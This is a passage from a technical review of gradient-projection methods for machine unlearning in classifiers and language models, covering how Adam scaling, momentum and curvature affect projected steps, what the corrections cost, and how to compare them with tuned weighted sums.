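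The formula uses the absolute change in retain loss, so an improvement on retained data also slows forgetting. This hardly matters for a classifier whose retain loss starts near zero. But when Chen and colleagues ran HAMU-Q on Llama-2-7B, the retain loss fell by 0.15, which would have cut $\lambda$ to about two millionths. Counting only increases in retain loss would fix this. The weight is also noisy, because a single image with a loss of 3 in a batch of 128 can cut it from 0.88 to about 0.4.

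Projection makes the choice of weight less critical. In the worked example, with $g_f = (4,0)$ and $g_r = (3,4)$, a plain weighted sum advances both goals only if the weight on ascent is between 0.43 and 0.68. After two-sided projection, any weight between 0 and 1 works, and the weight only affects how fast each goal advances.

An ablation on CIFAR-10, with 20 percent of the data forgotten, supports using both projection and the adaptive weight. Gradient ascent plus training on the retained data had an average gap of 16.91. Projection alone reduced it to 5.65, the adaptive weight alone to 4.89, and the two together to 2.04. With projection alone, retain accuracy was only 90.1 percent, almost ten points below the retrained model's, so correcting the direction did not prevent one update from overpowering the other.

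### How Adam undoes a projection

Adam keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient and multiplies that weight's step by $1/\sqrt{v}$. If one weight's gradients are usually ten times as large as another's, its factor is a tenth as large. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these factors. Ignoring momentum for now, the step is $-\eta Dg$ instead of $-\eta g$, and the forget loss changes by $-\eta\, g_f \cdot Dg$.

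Suppose $g_f = (1,1)$ and $g_r = (2,0)$. Ordinary projection turns the retain gradient into $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_f$. If Adam then scales the two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, the result is $(1,-0.1)$, whose dot product with $g_f$ is 0.9. The step lowers the forget loss by $0.9\eta$, compared with $2\eta$ without correction, so almost half of the conflict remains.

Scaling can also make the conflict test give the wrong result. A retain gradient of $(1,-2)$ has a dot product of −1 with $g_f$, so it seems harmless. After scaling, it becomes $(1,-0.2)$ and the dot product is +0.8, which indicates a conflict.

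To find a correction that survives scaling, let $z$ be the vector that the program finally multiplies by the learning rate. Adam proposes $Dg_r$, and the program looks for the closest $z$ that does not lower the forget loss. The measure of distance should make changes more expensive for weights that Adam moves cautiously:

$$\min_z \sum_i \frac{(z_i - D_i\, g_{r,i})^2}{D_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot z \le 0$$

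If $Dg_r$ violates the condition, the solution lies on the boundary, where $g_f \cdot z = 0$. There, the derivative of the distance must be a multiple of $g_f$, which means that $z = Dg_r - c\,Dg_f$ for some number $c$. Inserting this into $g_f \cdot z = 0$ gives

$$z = D\left(g_r - \frac{g_f \cdot Dg_r}{g_f \cdot Dg_f}\; g_f\right)$$

The only difference from ordinary projection is the $D$ in both dot products. In the example, $c = 2/1.1 \approx 1.82$, so the corrected gradient is $(0.18, -1.82)$. Adam scales it to $(0.18, -0.18)$, which is perpendicular to $g_f$.

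Here, this protection reduces the drop in retain loss from $4\eta$ to $0.36\eta$. The squared-sine rule still holds if the angle is measured after multiplying each gradient by $\sqrt{D}$. That angle is 17.5 degrees, while the original gradients are 45 degrees apart. An angle threshold tuned with one optimizer may therefore not suit another.

Adam also cancels lasting changes in the length of the gradient. If every gradient shrinks by half, $\sqrt{v}$ eventually halves too and the step returns to its old size. With the usual settings this takes thousands of steps, so the effect matters mainly in long runs. The relative weights of the two updates still matter, because they change the direction of the sum. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same factor, so ordinary projection works.

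### How momentum brings back old components

Adam and most versions of SGD step along a running average of gradients instead of the current one:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\, g$$

The usual value of $\beta$ is 0.9. Suppose uncorrected steps have brought the average in the worked example to $(3,4)$, and the program then starts projecting and adds the corrected gradient $(0,4)$. The new average is $(2.7, 4)$, which still has 90 percent of the conflict. It takes 22 corrected steps in a row to bring this below 10 percent. This especially affects methods with an angle threshold, because they alternate between corrected and uncorrected steps. Correcting every gradient doesn't fully solve the problem, because each corrected gradient is perpendicular only to the forget gradient at its own step.

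The remedy is to make the correction last, after momentum and scaling:

```
m = beta1 * m + (1 - beta1) * g_r
v = beta2 * v + (1 - beta2) * g_r^2
D = 1 / (sqrt(v) + small constant)      # one factor per weight
z = D * m
d = dot(g_f, z)
if d > 0:
    z = z - d / dot(g_f, D * g_f) * (D * g_f)
weights = weights - learning_rate * z
```

This omits Adam's correction for starting both averages at zero. The final $z$ is perpendicular to the current forget gradient whatever the averages contain. To protect retained data from a forgetting step, the program uses $g_r$ in place of $g_f$ in the last part and corrects when the dot product is negative. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies weight decay by shrinking the weights in a separate operation, and the program should include that shrinkage in $z$ before the test.

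### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind EUPMU) presents GU, a method that accounts for Adam's scaling. Like OrthoGrad, GU removes the part of the forget gradient that lies in the space spanned by retain gradients. It then adds a retain gradient without projecting it away from the forget gradient, so the problem of one-sided correction remains.

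The theory assumes that steps are small and the scaling factors stay fixed during each step. The method also needs retained data that represents what the model should keep, and it treats each weight's scaling as independent of the others. Under these assumptions, Zhou and colleagues argue that the retain losses do not change to first order exactly when the step is perpendicular to all retain gradients in Adam's geometry. Among such steps of a given length, the projected forgetting gradient gives the fastest progress on forgetting.

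The first claim needs correcting, because the first-order change in a loss is the ordinary dot product of its gradient and the step, whichever optimizer produced the step. The scaled condition applies to the gradient that goes into Adam, as derived above. The paper also defines the geometry in two ways. Its algorithm weights each entry by $1/v$, while an ablation uses $1/\sqrt{v}$, and only the second matches Adam's step. In the two-weight example, weighting by $1/v$ leaves a dot product of −0.18 instead of zero, which is still a smaller error than the 0.9 from ordinary projection. GU also projects the gradient before Adam applies momentum, so momentum can reintroduce old components.

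In practice, GU protects far fewer directions than the theory describes. It projects the forgetting gradient only in the last few blocks of the network, the final normalization and the output layer, and it protects at most $k$ directions for each group of weights. These directions come from the gradient of a loss that measures how far the model's outputs on retained text have moved from the original model's. At the first step the outputs haven't moved, so this gradient is zero and GU has no directions to protect. GU also keeps components of the forgetting gradient that help retention, up to half the length of the part perpendicular to the protected directions.

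Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods on TOFU. The table shows five of the results, first without GU and then with it, for Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Extraction strength measures how easily the model reproduces a text. The privacy score compares membership attacks on the unlearned model with those on a model that never saw the forget set. A score of 1 is perfect. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, and UNDIAL, CEU and WGA are other unlearning losses.

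| Setting | Extraction, forgotten | Extraction, retained | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, 1B, 10% forgotten | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| SimNPO, 3B, 5% forgotten | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.67 |
| UNDIAL, 1B, 10% forgotten | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.26 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| CEU, 1B, 5% forgotten | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.28 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.56 |
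| WGA, 1B, 1% forgotten | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.59 → 0.60 |

Across all 72 combinations of method, model size and forget set, GU improved extraction of retained text in 66 and usefulness in 62. It improved forgetting in 38, left it unchanged in 13 and made it worse in 21. GU is therefore more reliable at protecting retained knowledge than at improving forgetting, as expected from its design.

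Adam's scaling accounts for only a small part of the gain. With SimNPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, the extraction strength of forgotten text was 0.39 without GU, 0.21 with ordinary projection and 0.17 with the scaled version. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.01, so the difference between the two projections is probably real. The scaled version also did better on the smaller model (0.21 against 0.26), but the main results list 0.11 to 0.12 for the same combination, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. With SGD, GU reduced the score from 0.42 to 0.20. None of the ablations adds GU's output-matching loss without the projection, so that loss may also account for some of the gain.

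On the books in MUSE, GU lowered SimNPO's extraction strength for forgotten text from 0.14 to 0.08 and raised its score on retained questions from 0.51 to 0.60. On news articles, extraction strength fell from 0.18 to 0.10, while the retained score stayed at 0.41. The target privacy score is zero, but SimNPO scored −99.9 on news with and without GU. The original model scored −99.8, so an attacker could recognize the forgotten articles as easily as before unlearning.

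With SimNPO, GU barely improved unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Zhou and colleagues report that it lowered hazardous accuracy by 0.36 percent, but this is a relative change, from 41.92 to 41.77 percent, or about three of roughly 2,000 questions. Guessing would give 25 percent. With NPO, GU raised hazardous accuracy from 34.6 to 36.7 percent, so the model forgot less. With WGA, GU raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 25.5 to 55.0 percent, but hazardous accuracy also rose, from 24.6 to 38.2 percent. The best result came from ascent plus retain training, where GU lowered hazardous accuracy from 24.2 to 23.8 percent and raised MMLU accuracy from 47.7 to 49.4 percent.

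### Whole model, layers or singular directions

A program can compare the gradients across the whole model or separately in each layer. Suppose the dot product of $g_f$ and $g_r$ is +10 in one layer and −12 in another. The total is −2, so a whole-model test finds no conflict, and a plain fine-tuning step raises the forget loss by $2\eta$. A layer-wise test finds a conflict in the first layer and projects the retain gradient there, so the forget loss rises by $12\eta$. However, the projected step makes less progress on retained data in that layer.

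Layer-wise projection is stricter because one layer can't compensate for another. To first order, it never makes more progress on the retained data than whole-model projection. If it works better in an experiment, the reason must be something the first-order calculation leaves out, such as noise or curvature, or the greater weight layer-wise projection puts on the protected goal.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions of HAMU on a ResNet-20. The layer-wise version divides the required forgetting $Q$ among the layers in proportion to the product of each layer's two gradient lengths. With this version, the measured rise in the forget loss was almost exactly proportional to $Q$ ($R^2 = 0.999$). With one constraint for the whole model, the rise was smaller, and at low values of $Q$ the forget loss fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the versions differ because the linear approximation is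 more accurate within a layer. Another likely reason is that layers that already forget more than their share keep the surplus, whereas the whole-model version targets exactly $Q$ whenever it corrects a step. The comparison plots only the goal that each method constrains, so it does not show whether the extra forgetting reduced retained performance more.

Xiao and colleagues measured both goals on Zephyr-7B-beta, using gradient ascent plus retain training, and compared PCGrad applied to the whole model with PCGrad applied to each module separately. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on hazardous questions and the second is the MMLU score. The MMLU score was 59.8 before unlearning.

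| Level of correction | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.7 / 55.6 |
| Whole model | 24.8 / 51.0 | 28.1 / 58.1 |
| Each module | 24.5 / 53.0 | 27.0 / 58.5 |
| Each weight (SAGO) | 26.0 / 54.1 | 26.2 / 59.7 |

In the biosecurity test, applying any correction mattered far more than whether it was applied per module or to the whole model. Module-wise projection scored two points higher than the whole-model version in that test, but only 0.4 points higher in the cybersecurity test, a difference about the size of MMLU's sampling error. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so this is modest evidence for module-wise correction.

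Spectral Saliency, from Bai and colleagues, applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer's summed gradient. It keeps a fixed share of the singular directions, the strongest ones, and drops the rest. If a direction's strength is at most half the sum of the lengths of its forgetting and retain parts, the angle between those parts is at least 120 degrees, so they largely cancel.

A weak direction can come from strong conflict between the forgetting and retain parts or from little signal in both. For example, parts of 10 and −9 add up to 1, but so do two parts of 0.5. The method drops the direction in either case. Bai and colleagues could have measured the conflict directly, but they would have had to compute the two gradients separately.

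The correction's benefit depends on the task. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 forgotten, the average gap was 1.10, compared with 1.21 for SalUn. The gap shrank by 18 percent with half of CIFAR-10 forgotten and by 27.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet. For language models, the average gain on TOFU was only 0.0125.

The analysis also suggests caution with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives all singular directions about the same strength. If the weak directions of the summed gradient carry the most conflict, Muon will amplify them. Muon also mixes the entries of each gradient matrix, so the formula with one factor per weight does not apply. The program can instead project Muon's final step using ordinary dot products.

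### What the correction costs

The extra cost comes mainly from computing and storing another gradient. A backward pass is the computation that produces a gradient.

| Method | Backward passes per step | Extra vectors in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | One, on retained data | None |
| Weighted sum or Spectral Saliency | One, on both batches | None |
| EUPMU | One, on both batches, plus a loss measurement | None |
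| Projection or HAMU | Two, one per batch | One gradient |
| CUFG | One, plus a pass over forgotten data each epoch | One gradient |
| GU | One on both batches, plus one for the output-matching loss | Up to $k$ for each projected group |

For a model with 7 billion weights, a 16-bit gradient takes 14 gigabytes of memory. Training all the weights with Adam typically takes about 112 gigabytes, excluding activations: 28 for the 16-bit weights and gradient, and 84 for Adam's two averages and a copy of the weights, all at 32-bit precision. A second gradient adds about an eighth to that total. Eight protected directions for the whole model would add another 112 gigabytes, which explains why GU projects only some of the layers. For the last two blocks and the output layer of Llama-2-7B, eight directions would take about 9 gigabytes. With small LoRA adapters, a second gradient may take only a few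 megabytes.

The projection itself needs very little arithmetic. A forward and backward pass together take about six operations per weight and token. For 32 texts of 512 tokens, that is 700 trillion operations, while the dot products and subtraction take about 40 billion. Most of the added time goes to the second backward pass, which roughly doubles the work of plain fine-tuning if both batches are the same size. A weighted sum already processes both batches, so projection should take little more time than that, yet in the EUPMU ablation PCGrad took 1.76 times as long per epoch. Computing the forget gradient only every tenth step would reduce the extra work to about 10 percent, but the steps in between would use an outdated gradient.

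CUFG took 32 percent longer than fine-tuning (5.44 minutes against 4.13). Processing 5,000 forgotten images for every 45,000 retained ones should add at most 11 percent. The rest of the extra time probably comes from scoring the images' difficulty and handling the gradients at every batch.

On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, GU with $k = 8$ increased the run time from 226 to 231 seconds and peak memory from 20.3 to 21.0 gigabytes. These increases are surprisingly small for a method with an extra backward pass. Raising $k$ to 32 added only 0.2 gigabytes. Storing 24 more directions for just one block of this model would take almost 3 gigabytes, so GU probably never stored that many. Forgetting was just as good with $k = 1$, so a single direction may be enough.

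Chen and colleagues recommend layer-wise correction partly because the work is easy to divide among several processors. A whole-model test also needs little communication, since each processor can compute its part of the dot product and send a single number, but no layer can update until all the gradients are ready.

The amount of compute Spectral Saliency needs at this scale is less clear. Bai and colleagues found the SVD's overhead negligible, but Zhou and colleagues call repeated layer-wise SVDs prohibitive for large language models. A full SVD of one large weight matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model takes on the order of a trillion operations, and the model has more than 200 matrices. Computing only the strongest directions would require fewer operations.

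### An ordered procedure

1. Choose the quantity to protect (the forget loss, the retain loss or both) and the forget loss at which the run should end.
2. Compute $g_f$ and $g_r$ from ordinary losses at the same weights. In networks with batch normalization, don't let the forgotten images update the stored averages.
3. Adjust the relative weights of the two updates, for example according to the change in the retain loss.
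4. Let the optimizer apply momentum, scaling and weight decay, but hold back the resulting step.
5. Take the dot product of this step with each protected gradient. Sum it at 32-bit precision, because small terms can vanish in a long 16-bit sum.
6. Correct the step if a protected loss would move the wrong way. If both losses need protection, check both dot products again afterwards, since the second correction can undo the first.
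7. Apply any limit on the step's total length, which leaves its direction unchanged. Limiting individual entries would change the direction, so that must come before the correction.
8. Take the step, and measure both losses on fixed samples at regular intervals.

The program should log these quantities during the run:

- the lengths of $g_f$ and $g_r$, and their cosine before and after the optimizer's scaling
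- the share of steps that it corrects, and how much of each step the correction removes
- the dot products of the final step with both gradients, next to the measured changes in the two losses
- the weight on each update, and the age of any stored gradient
- the conflict in each layer, at least occasionally
- the time per step and the peak memory

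## Checking whether the correction helped

The quantities logged during a run show whether the program corrected its steps as intended. But it takes more runs to find out whether the correction brought the final model closer to the retrained one, and whether a simpler method would have come just as close.

### The runs to compare

The first comparison is with a run that omits the correction but uses the same starting model and batches. It shows whether the correction made a difference, but not why, because projection and averaging also change the length of the step and the relative weight of the two updates. Either change could explain an improvement.

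A second run takes little compute and can separate these explanations. Two-sided projection adds $g_r$ and $u$ with weights that change from step to step (1.48 and 1.75 in the worked example). The first run can log these weights, and the second can use their averages as fixed weights. If the second run does as well, the correction helped only by finding a good weighting. For a method with an angle threshold, another run can apply the correction to the same number of steps, chosen at random. If the result is the same, measuring the angle was unnecessary.

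The comparison with a tuned weighted sum is the hardest to get right. A researcher who tries six thresholds and five learning rates for the correction should also try six weights and five learning rates for the weighted sum. With equal computing time, the researcher could try even more settings for the weighted sum, since explicit gradient surgery takes twice as much computation, according to Zhou and colleagues, who developed EUPMU.

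A corrected model and an uncorrected one are hard to compare if they have forgotten different amounts. Plotting the uncorrected method's retained performance against forgetting, for every weight tried, gives a better baseline. The correction helps only if it retains more performance than the uncorrected method does at the same level of forgetting.

Repeating each run with several random seeds is necessary, but not enough to show that a correction helped. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) simulated researchers who each try three learning rates, spaced a factor of ten apart, but start from different values. The best result varied six to seven times as much between these searches as results varied between seeds at one fixed setting. An improvement that is large compared with the variation between seeds can therefore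 come from a lucky choice of learning rates.

### How much forgetting is enough

The comparison also needs a target for forgetting. A higher forget loss is better only up to that of the retrained model, which depends on what the model has to forget. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, retrained image classifiers ten times for each setting, and the table gives those models' average errors.

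| Forgotten data | Error on forgotten images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 24.9% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 32.8% | 32.7% |
| Photographs of faces, 10% of identities | 100% | 13.0% |

When the forgotten images are chosen at random, the retrained model does about as well on them as on the test images, but when a whole class or person is forgotten, it gets every image of that class or person wrong.

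When the forgotten data is a random sample, overshooting the target is also a privacy problem. If the loss on the forgotten examples is far above the loss on other unseen examples, an attacker can use the difference to identify them. This happened in the HAMU test on Llama-2-7B, where the plain sum had a membership score of 0.19. Random guessing would score 0.5, and an attacker who reversed every prediction would have scored 0.81.

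A similar problem can arise when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. On four-choice questions, a model without the knowledge should score about 25 percent. A score of 10 percent would mean that the model is avoiding the right answers, so it must still have some information about them.

For a random forget set, test data can replace the retrained model as the standard. Other forget sets need a different substitute, especially when a language model's original training data isn't available. *FIT to Forget* (2026) uses invented examples, which could not have been in the model's earlier training data. Fine-tuning on all of them produces a stand-in for the original model, and fine-tuning only on those to be kept produces one for the retrained model. The method also handles a series of deletion requests by interpolating between stored models instead of keeping one for every request. The weakness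 of testing with invented examples is that a model may forget a recent fine-tuning example more easily than a fact that appeared throughout its original training data.

### The case for tuned weighted sums

PCGrad originated in multi-task learning, where two groups independently found in 2022 that projection brought little or no benefit over weighted sums.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialized methods, including PCGrad, with the simplest baseline, an unweighted sum of the losses. The baseline added only standard measures against overfitting, such as weight penalties and early stopping. The tests covered three image datasets and simulated robots that had to learn 10 or 50 tasks. None of the specialized methods consistently beat the plain sum. On a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 labels to predict,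 PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. Unlearning has only two losses, so PCGrad adds far less time there.

Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling each task's loss at every step. With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. They suggest that the specialized methods help mainly by preventing overfitting, which less compute-intensive techniques can also do. They acknowledge that their searches were limited and that minimizing the plain sum of the losses may do worse in settings they did not test.

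Xin and colleagues instead tuned the weights. They trained translation models from English into French and another language, using a small network so that the tasks would compete for capacity. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine weights and six learning rates. The results of PCGrad and competing methods fell on the curve traced by the weighted sums, never beyond it. The weights that these methods assigned hardly changed during most runs, so fixed weights could replace them.

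For French and Romanian, the weighted sum did clearly better than the specialized methods. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages at once, while the specialized methods stayed near equal weights.

Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains that other researchers reported to poorly tuned baselines. On the celebrity faces, published error rates varied far more between laboratories than between methods. Rates for PCGrad ranged from 8.7 to 10.0 percent, and those for weighted sums covered almost the same range. One of these papers reported 10.01 percent for PCGrad and 9.99 percent for the weighted sum.

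The two groups disagree about whether the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, but Xin and colleagues got most of their best trade-offs on a dataset of street scenes with a weight below 0.2 on one of the two tasks. In unlearning, there is no particular reason to prefer equal weights, because the ascent gradient grows during the run.

### The replies

The main theoretical reply is *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023). A trade-off is *Pareto optimal* if no other model does better on one task without doing worse on another. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), each such trade-off can be reached by minimizing a weighted sum of the losses with suitable weights. Hu and colleagues show that this isn't always possible for a small linear network whose shared hidden layer is too narrow for all the tasks. The achievable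 results then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced trade-off can lie in a valley where two of them meet, which no choice of weights reaches.

They confirmed this on robot-arm data, using three tasks and a hidden layer of width one. They fitted 100,000 models with random weights, and nearly all favored one or two tasks. MGDA, a multi-task method, found balanced solutions. They did not test PCGrad in this experiment and do not recommend any particular method.

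This result is little reason to prefer projection for unlearning. If the network is wide enough, one model is best for every task, and minimizing the weighted sum leads to it whatever the weights. Hu and colleagues also prove that weighted sums can reach every trade-off if all pairs of tasks have non-negative correlation after flipping the signs of some tasks' targets. With two tasks, flipping at most one sign is always enough. In their model, weighted sums can therefore miss trade-offs only when there are at least three tasks, and unlearning usually combines two losses. This limitation could matter for a method that protects several groups of retained data separately. Hu and colleagues write that they do not mean to refute Xin and colleagues, whose experimental findings they consider valuable.

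The usual benchmarks may also contain too little conflict for a correction to matter. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes several of them as weakly conflicting, including one with overlapping digits that both 2022 studies used. The method it presents matches or beats PCGrad on these benchmarks. However, Xin and colleagues found no benefit even with French and Chinese, which they picked because they expected strong interference.

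*Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025), which proposes a projection method, accepts part of this criticism. It concedes that, in the ideal case, no method dominates and each only picks a different trade-off. The practical argument for projection is that searching for weights takes a lot of compute, as Xin and colleagues admit. *AutoScale* (2025) tries to shorten the search by using measurements such as gradient conflict and relative gradient length to choose the weights of an ordinary sum.

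Adaptive weights could suit unlearning better than multi-task learning. A multi-task translation model trains until both losses settle. In unlearning with gradient ascent, the weighted sum $L_r - wL_f$ may have no minimum, because the forget loss can rise without limit. The result then depends on the path training takes and when it stops. All nine fixed weights failed in *GDR-GMA*, which illustrates the difficulty but only supports changing the weight during the run. EUPMU and SAUL do that without measuring any angle.

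### LUR and a weighted-sum test in unlearning

The unlearning studies from 2025 and 2026 often include a plain sum as a baseline, but none of those covered here tunes the sum's weights and learning rates as thoroughly as Xin and colleagues did. Patel and Qiu provide one of the cleaner comparisons. Their method, LUR, trains the model toward parameters at which forgetting and retention no longer conflict, rather than correcting individual steps.

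LUR first takes a trial fine-tuning step and measures the unlearning loss after it. With the unlearning loss $L_u = -L_f$ and a small trial learning rate $a$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta) + L_u\bigl(\theta - a\,g_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

Expanding the second term to first order gives

$$L_u(\theta - a\,g_r) \approx L_u(\theta) - a\,u\cdot g_r = L_u(\theta) + a\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

The added penalty, $a\,g_f\cdot g_r$, is the amount by which the trial step would lower the forget loss. In the worked example, it is $0.01 \times 12 = 0.12$. The optimizer can reduce this penalty by moving to weights where the conflict angle is larger, or by shrinking the retain gradient, because the penalty depends on the dot product and not on the angle alone. Patel and Qiu plot a higher cosine between $u$ and $g_r$ than with the plain sum, but only for one late layer.

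The next table compares LUR with a plain sum of the same two losses. The last column gives accuracy on the forgotten images minus accuracy on the test images, for the retrained model, the plain sum and LUR in that order. A large positive difference again suggests too little forgetting, and a negative difference suggests too much.

| Forgotten data | Average gap, plain sum | Average gap, LUR | Forgotten minus test accuracy |
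|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 3.15 | 0.89 | 0.6 / 5.1 / 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 3.51 | 2.62 | 0.5 / 3.7 / 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 4.28 | 3.96 | 0.4 / −4.1 / −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 15.64 | 8.07 | −0.1 / 14.0 / 4.3 |
| Faces, 10% of identities | 0.17 | 0.10 | |
| Faces, 50% of identities | 18.70 | 0.95 | |

LUR was closer to the retrained model in every row, and the last column shows that this was not due to general damage. The improvement was small in two rows and very large in two others.

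The plain sum's worst results seem to come from a badly chosen weight. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 forgotten, it misclassified only 1.2 percent of the forgotten images, far below the target of 5.2 percent, so it needed more weight on forgetting. With half of the faces forgotten, its test accuracy fell to 45.2 percent, against 88.1 percent for the retrained model, so it needed less weight on forgetting. Patel and Qiu do not describe tuning this weight for the classifiers. The comparison therefore shows that LUR beats an untuned sum, but not how much of its advantage would remain after tuning.

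The average gap also understates how far a typical run falls from the retrained model, which matters to someone who unlearns a model only once. Patel and Qiu average the ten runs before taking the difference, so errors in opposite directions cancel. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 forgotten, LUR's forget-set error averaged 5.52 percent, 0.33 points from the retrained model's error. Its standard deviation was 2.16 points, so if the runs follow a bell curve, a typical one missed the retrained model's error by about 1.7 points.

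LUR's lead over other methods is less consistent. Patel and Qiu write that it had the smallest average gap in all their tests where half the data was forgotten, but on CIFAR-10 its gap was 2.62 and SalUn's was 2.18. For image generators, LUR almost matched EUPMU. A classifier recognized the removed object class in 0.04 percent of LUR's images, and the damage to other images was about the same, with an FID of 0.98 for LUR and 1.03 for EUPMU. LUR also needs second derivatives, because the trial step depends on the weights. Even so, it took 2.82 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.68 for SalUn and 6.33 for Scissorhands, a method that projects gradients explicitly.

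*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) studies methods that first perturb the weights to raise the forget loss, then train on retained data from there. If the gradients conflict, the perturbation also raises the retain loss, and the retain step has to begin by undoing that increase. The proposed method, ROSU, avoids this by keeping the perturbation perpendicular to the retain gradient.

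### Why fewer conflicts may not mean better unlearning

A drop in conflict during the run may not be a reliable sign that a correction helped. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind HAMU) measured conflict in language models that recommend films and books and had to forget 20 percent of their training data. It counted a conflict as severe if the cosine between the unlearning and retain gradients was below −0.02. PCGrad reduced the share of severe conflicts only marginally, and in some cases increased it.

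A cosine of −0.02 corresponds to a conflict angle of 88.9 degrees, so many of these "severe" conflicts may have been very mild. At that angle, projection would remove 0.04 percent of a step's progress. Gradient noise could also move a cosine across this threshold in either direction.

PCGrad's result is not surprising, because PCGrad changes the step and not the gradients. The program computes new gradients at the next step, and nothing in the method makes them conflict less. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, PCGrad's gradients also conflicted more than those of the uncorrected run. A useful check of PCGrad would measure the corrected step and the resulting losses.

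CURE, the proposed method, tries to separate the two goals inside the network. It estimates which attention heads and other modules contribute most to the predictions on each set. It updates modules that matter only for the forgotten data with the forget gradient, and those that matter only for the retained data with the retain gradient. Shared modules get both gradients, and CURE applies two-sided projection only to these modules, when their gradients conflict.

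CURE reduced the share of severe conflicts by 55 to 76 percent compared with E2URec, which trains the model to imitate teacher models. These figures are for the film data according to the paper's text, but for the book data according to the caption. CURE's outputs on the forgotten data were also the closest to the retrained model's, and it kept more accuracy than PCGrad. On the book data with Llama-2-7B, CURE's more precise version took 4,100 seconds, compared with 16,700 for PCGrad and 128,000 for retraining.

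These results don't show that reducing conflict caused the improvement. CURE also updates different modules and selects retained examples that are close to the forgotten ones. WISE, which edits only later layers, also had fewer conflicts, but its outputs on the book data were much further from the retrained model's. CURE's results also still depended on how heavily it weighted retention. When Chen and colleagues raised that weight from 0.2 to 0.6, a standard score for recommendation quality rose from 71.3 to 75.3, while the distance between CURE's outputs and the retrained model's stayed the same.

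### Failures that the dot products do not reveal

A program can remove every measured conflict and still produce a bad model. One reason is curvature. A step along $-\eta v$ changes the retain loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\, g_r\cdot v + \tfrac12\eta^2\, v^\top H v$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. Projection sets the first term to zero, so the second term is all that remains.

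Bai and colleagues prove that, for a step along one singular direction, the first-order term reliably predicts whether a loss rises or falls only below a certain learning rate. The same argument for a whole step gives the limit

$$\eta < \frac{2\,|g_r\cdot v|}{\beta\,\|v\|^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest curvature. For a perfectly projected step, the dot product is zero and so is the limit. No learning rate is small enough to guarantee that the protected loss won't rise at all, though a small one keeps the rise small.

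In the worked example, GRU's projected ascent moves along $(-2.56, 1.92)$, with squared length 10.24. Suppose the retain loss has a curvature of 100 in every direction. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step then raises the retain loss by 0.051. If the program projects again at every step and the projected gradient keeps the same length, ten steps raise the retain loss by 0.51 and the forget loss by about 1.02 to first order. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.001 raise the forget loss by the same first-order amount, but the retain loss by only 0.05.

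*UNO* (2025) reports this kind of sensitivity in an image generator that had to forget the digit 1. Gradient surgery with an ascent step was prone to destroying the other digits unless the learning rate was small and carefully tuned. The comparison used 53 steps at a rate of 0.001 and 530 steps at 0.00001. The learning rate summed over all steps was therefore ten times smaller in the second run, which could explain part of its stability.

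Curvature damage makes the protected loss drift upward even though the dot products with the full gradient are zero. If curvature is the cause, dividing the learning rate by ten and taking ten times as many steps should remove about nine tenths of the drift. Damage from gradient noise or from an optimizer that changes the corrected step is proportional to the total distance moved, so most of it remains.

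The correction can also block general skills that the retrained model also has, since the angle does not distinguish them from memorization. When this happens, accuracy on test images falls together with accuracy on the forgotten images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with half of the data forgotten, LUR almost exactly matched the target forget-set error, but its test accuracy was 4.3 points too low and its retain accuracy 12.8 points too low.

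A control can detect this during the run. The program computes the gradient on held-out images that resemble the forgotten ones but were never in the training data, and measures its angle to the retain gradient. If this angle is about the same as the conflict angle, the conflict probably comes from general skills. If the conflict angle is clearly smaller, that suggests a cause specific to the forgotten images. The held-out and forgotten batches should be the same size because noise affects the angle. Even then, the comparison can be imperfect because the model fits the forgotten images better.

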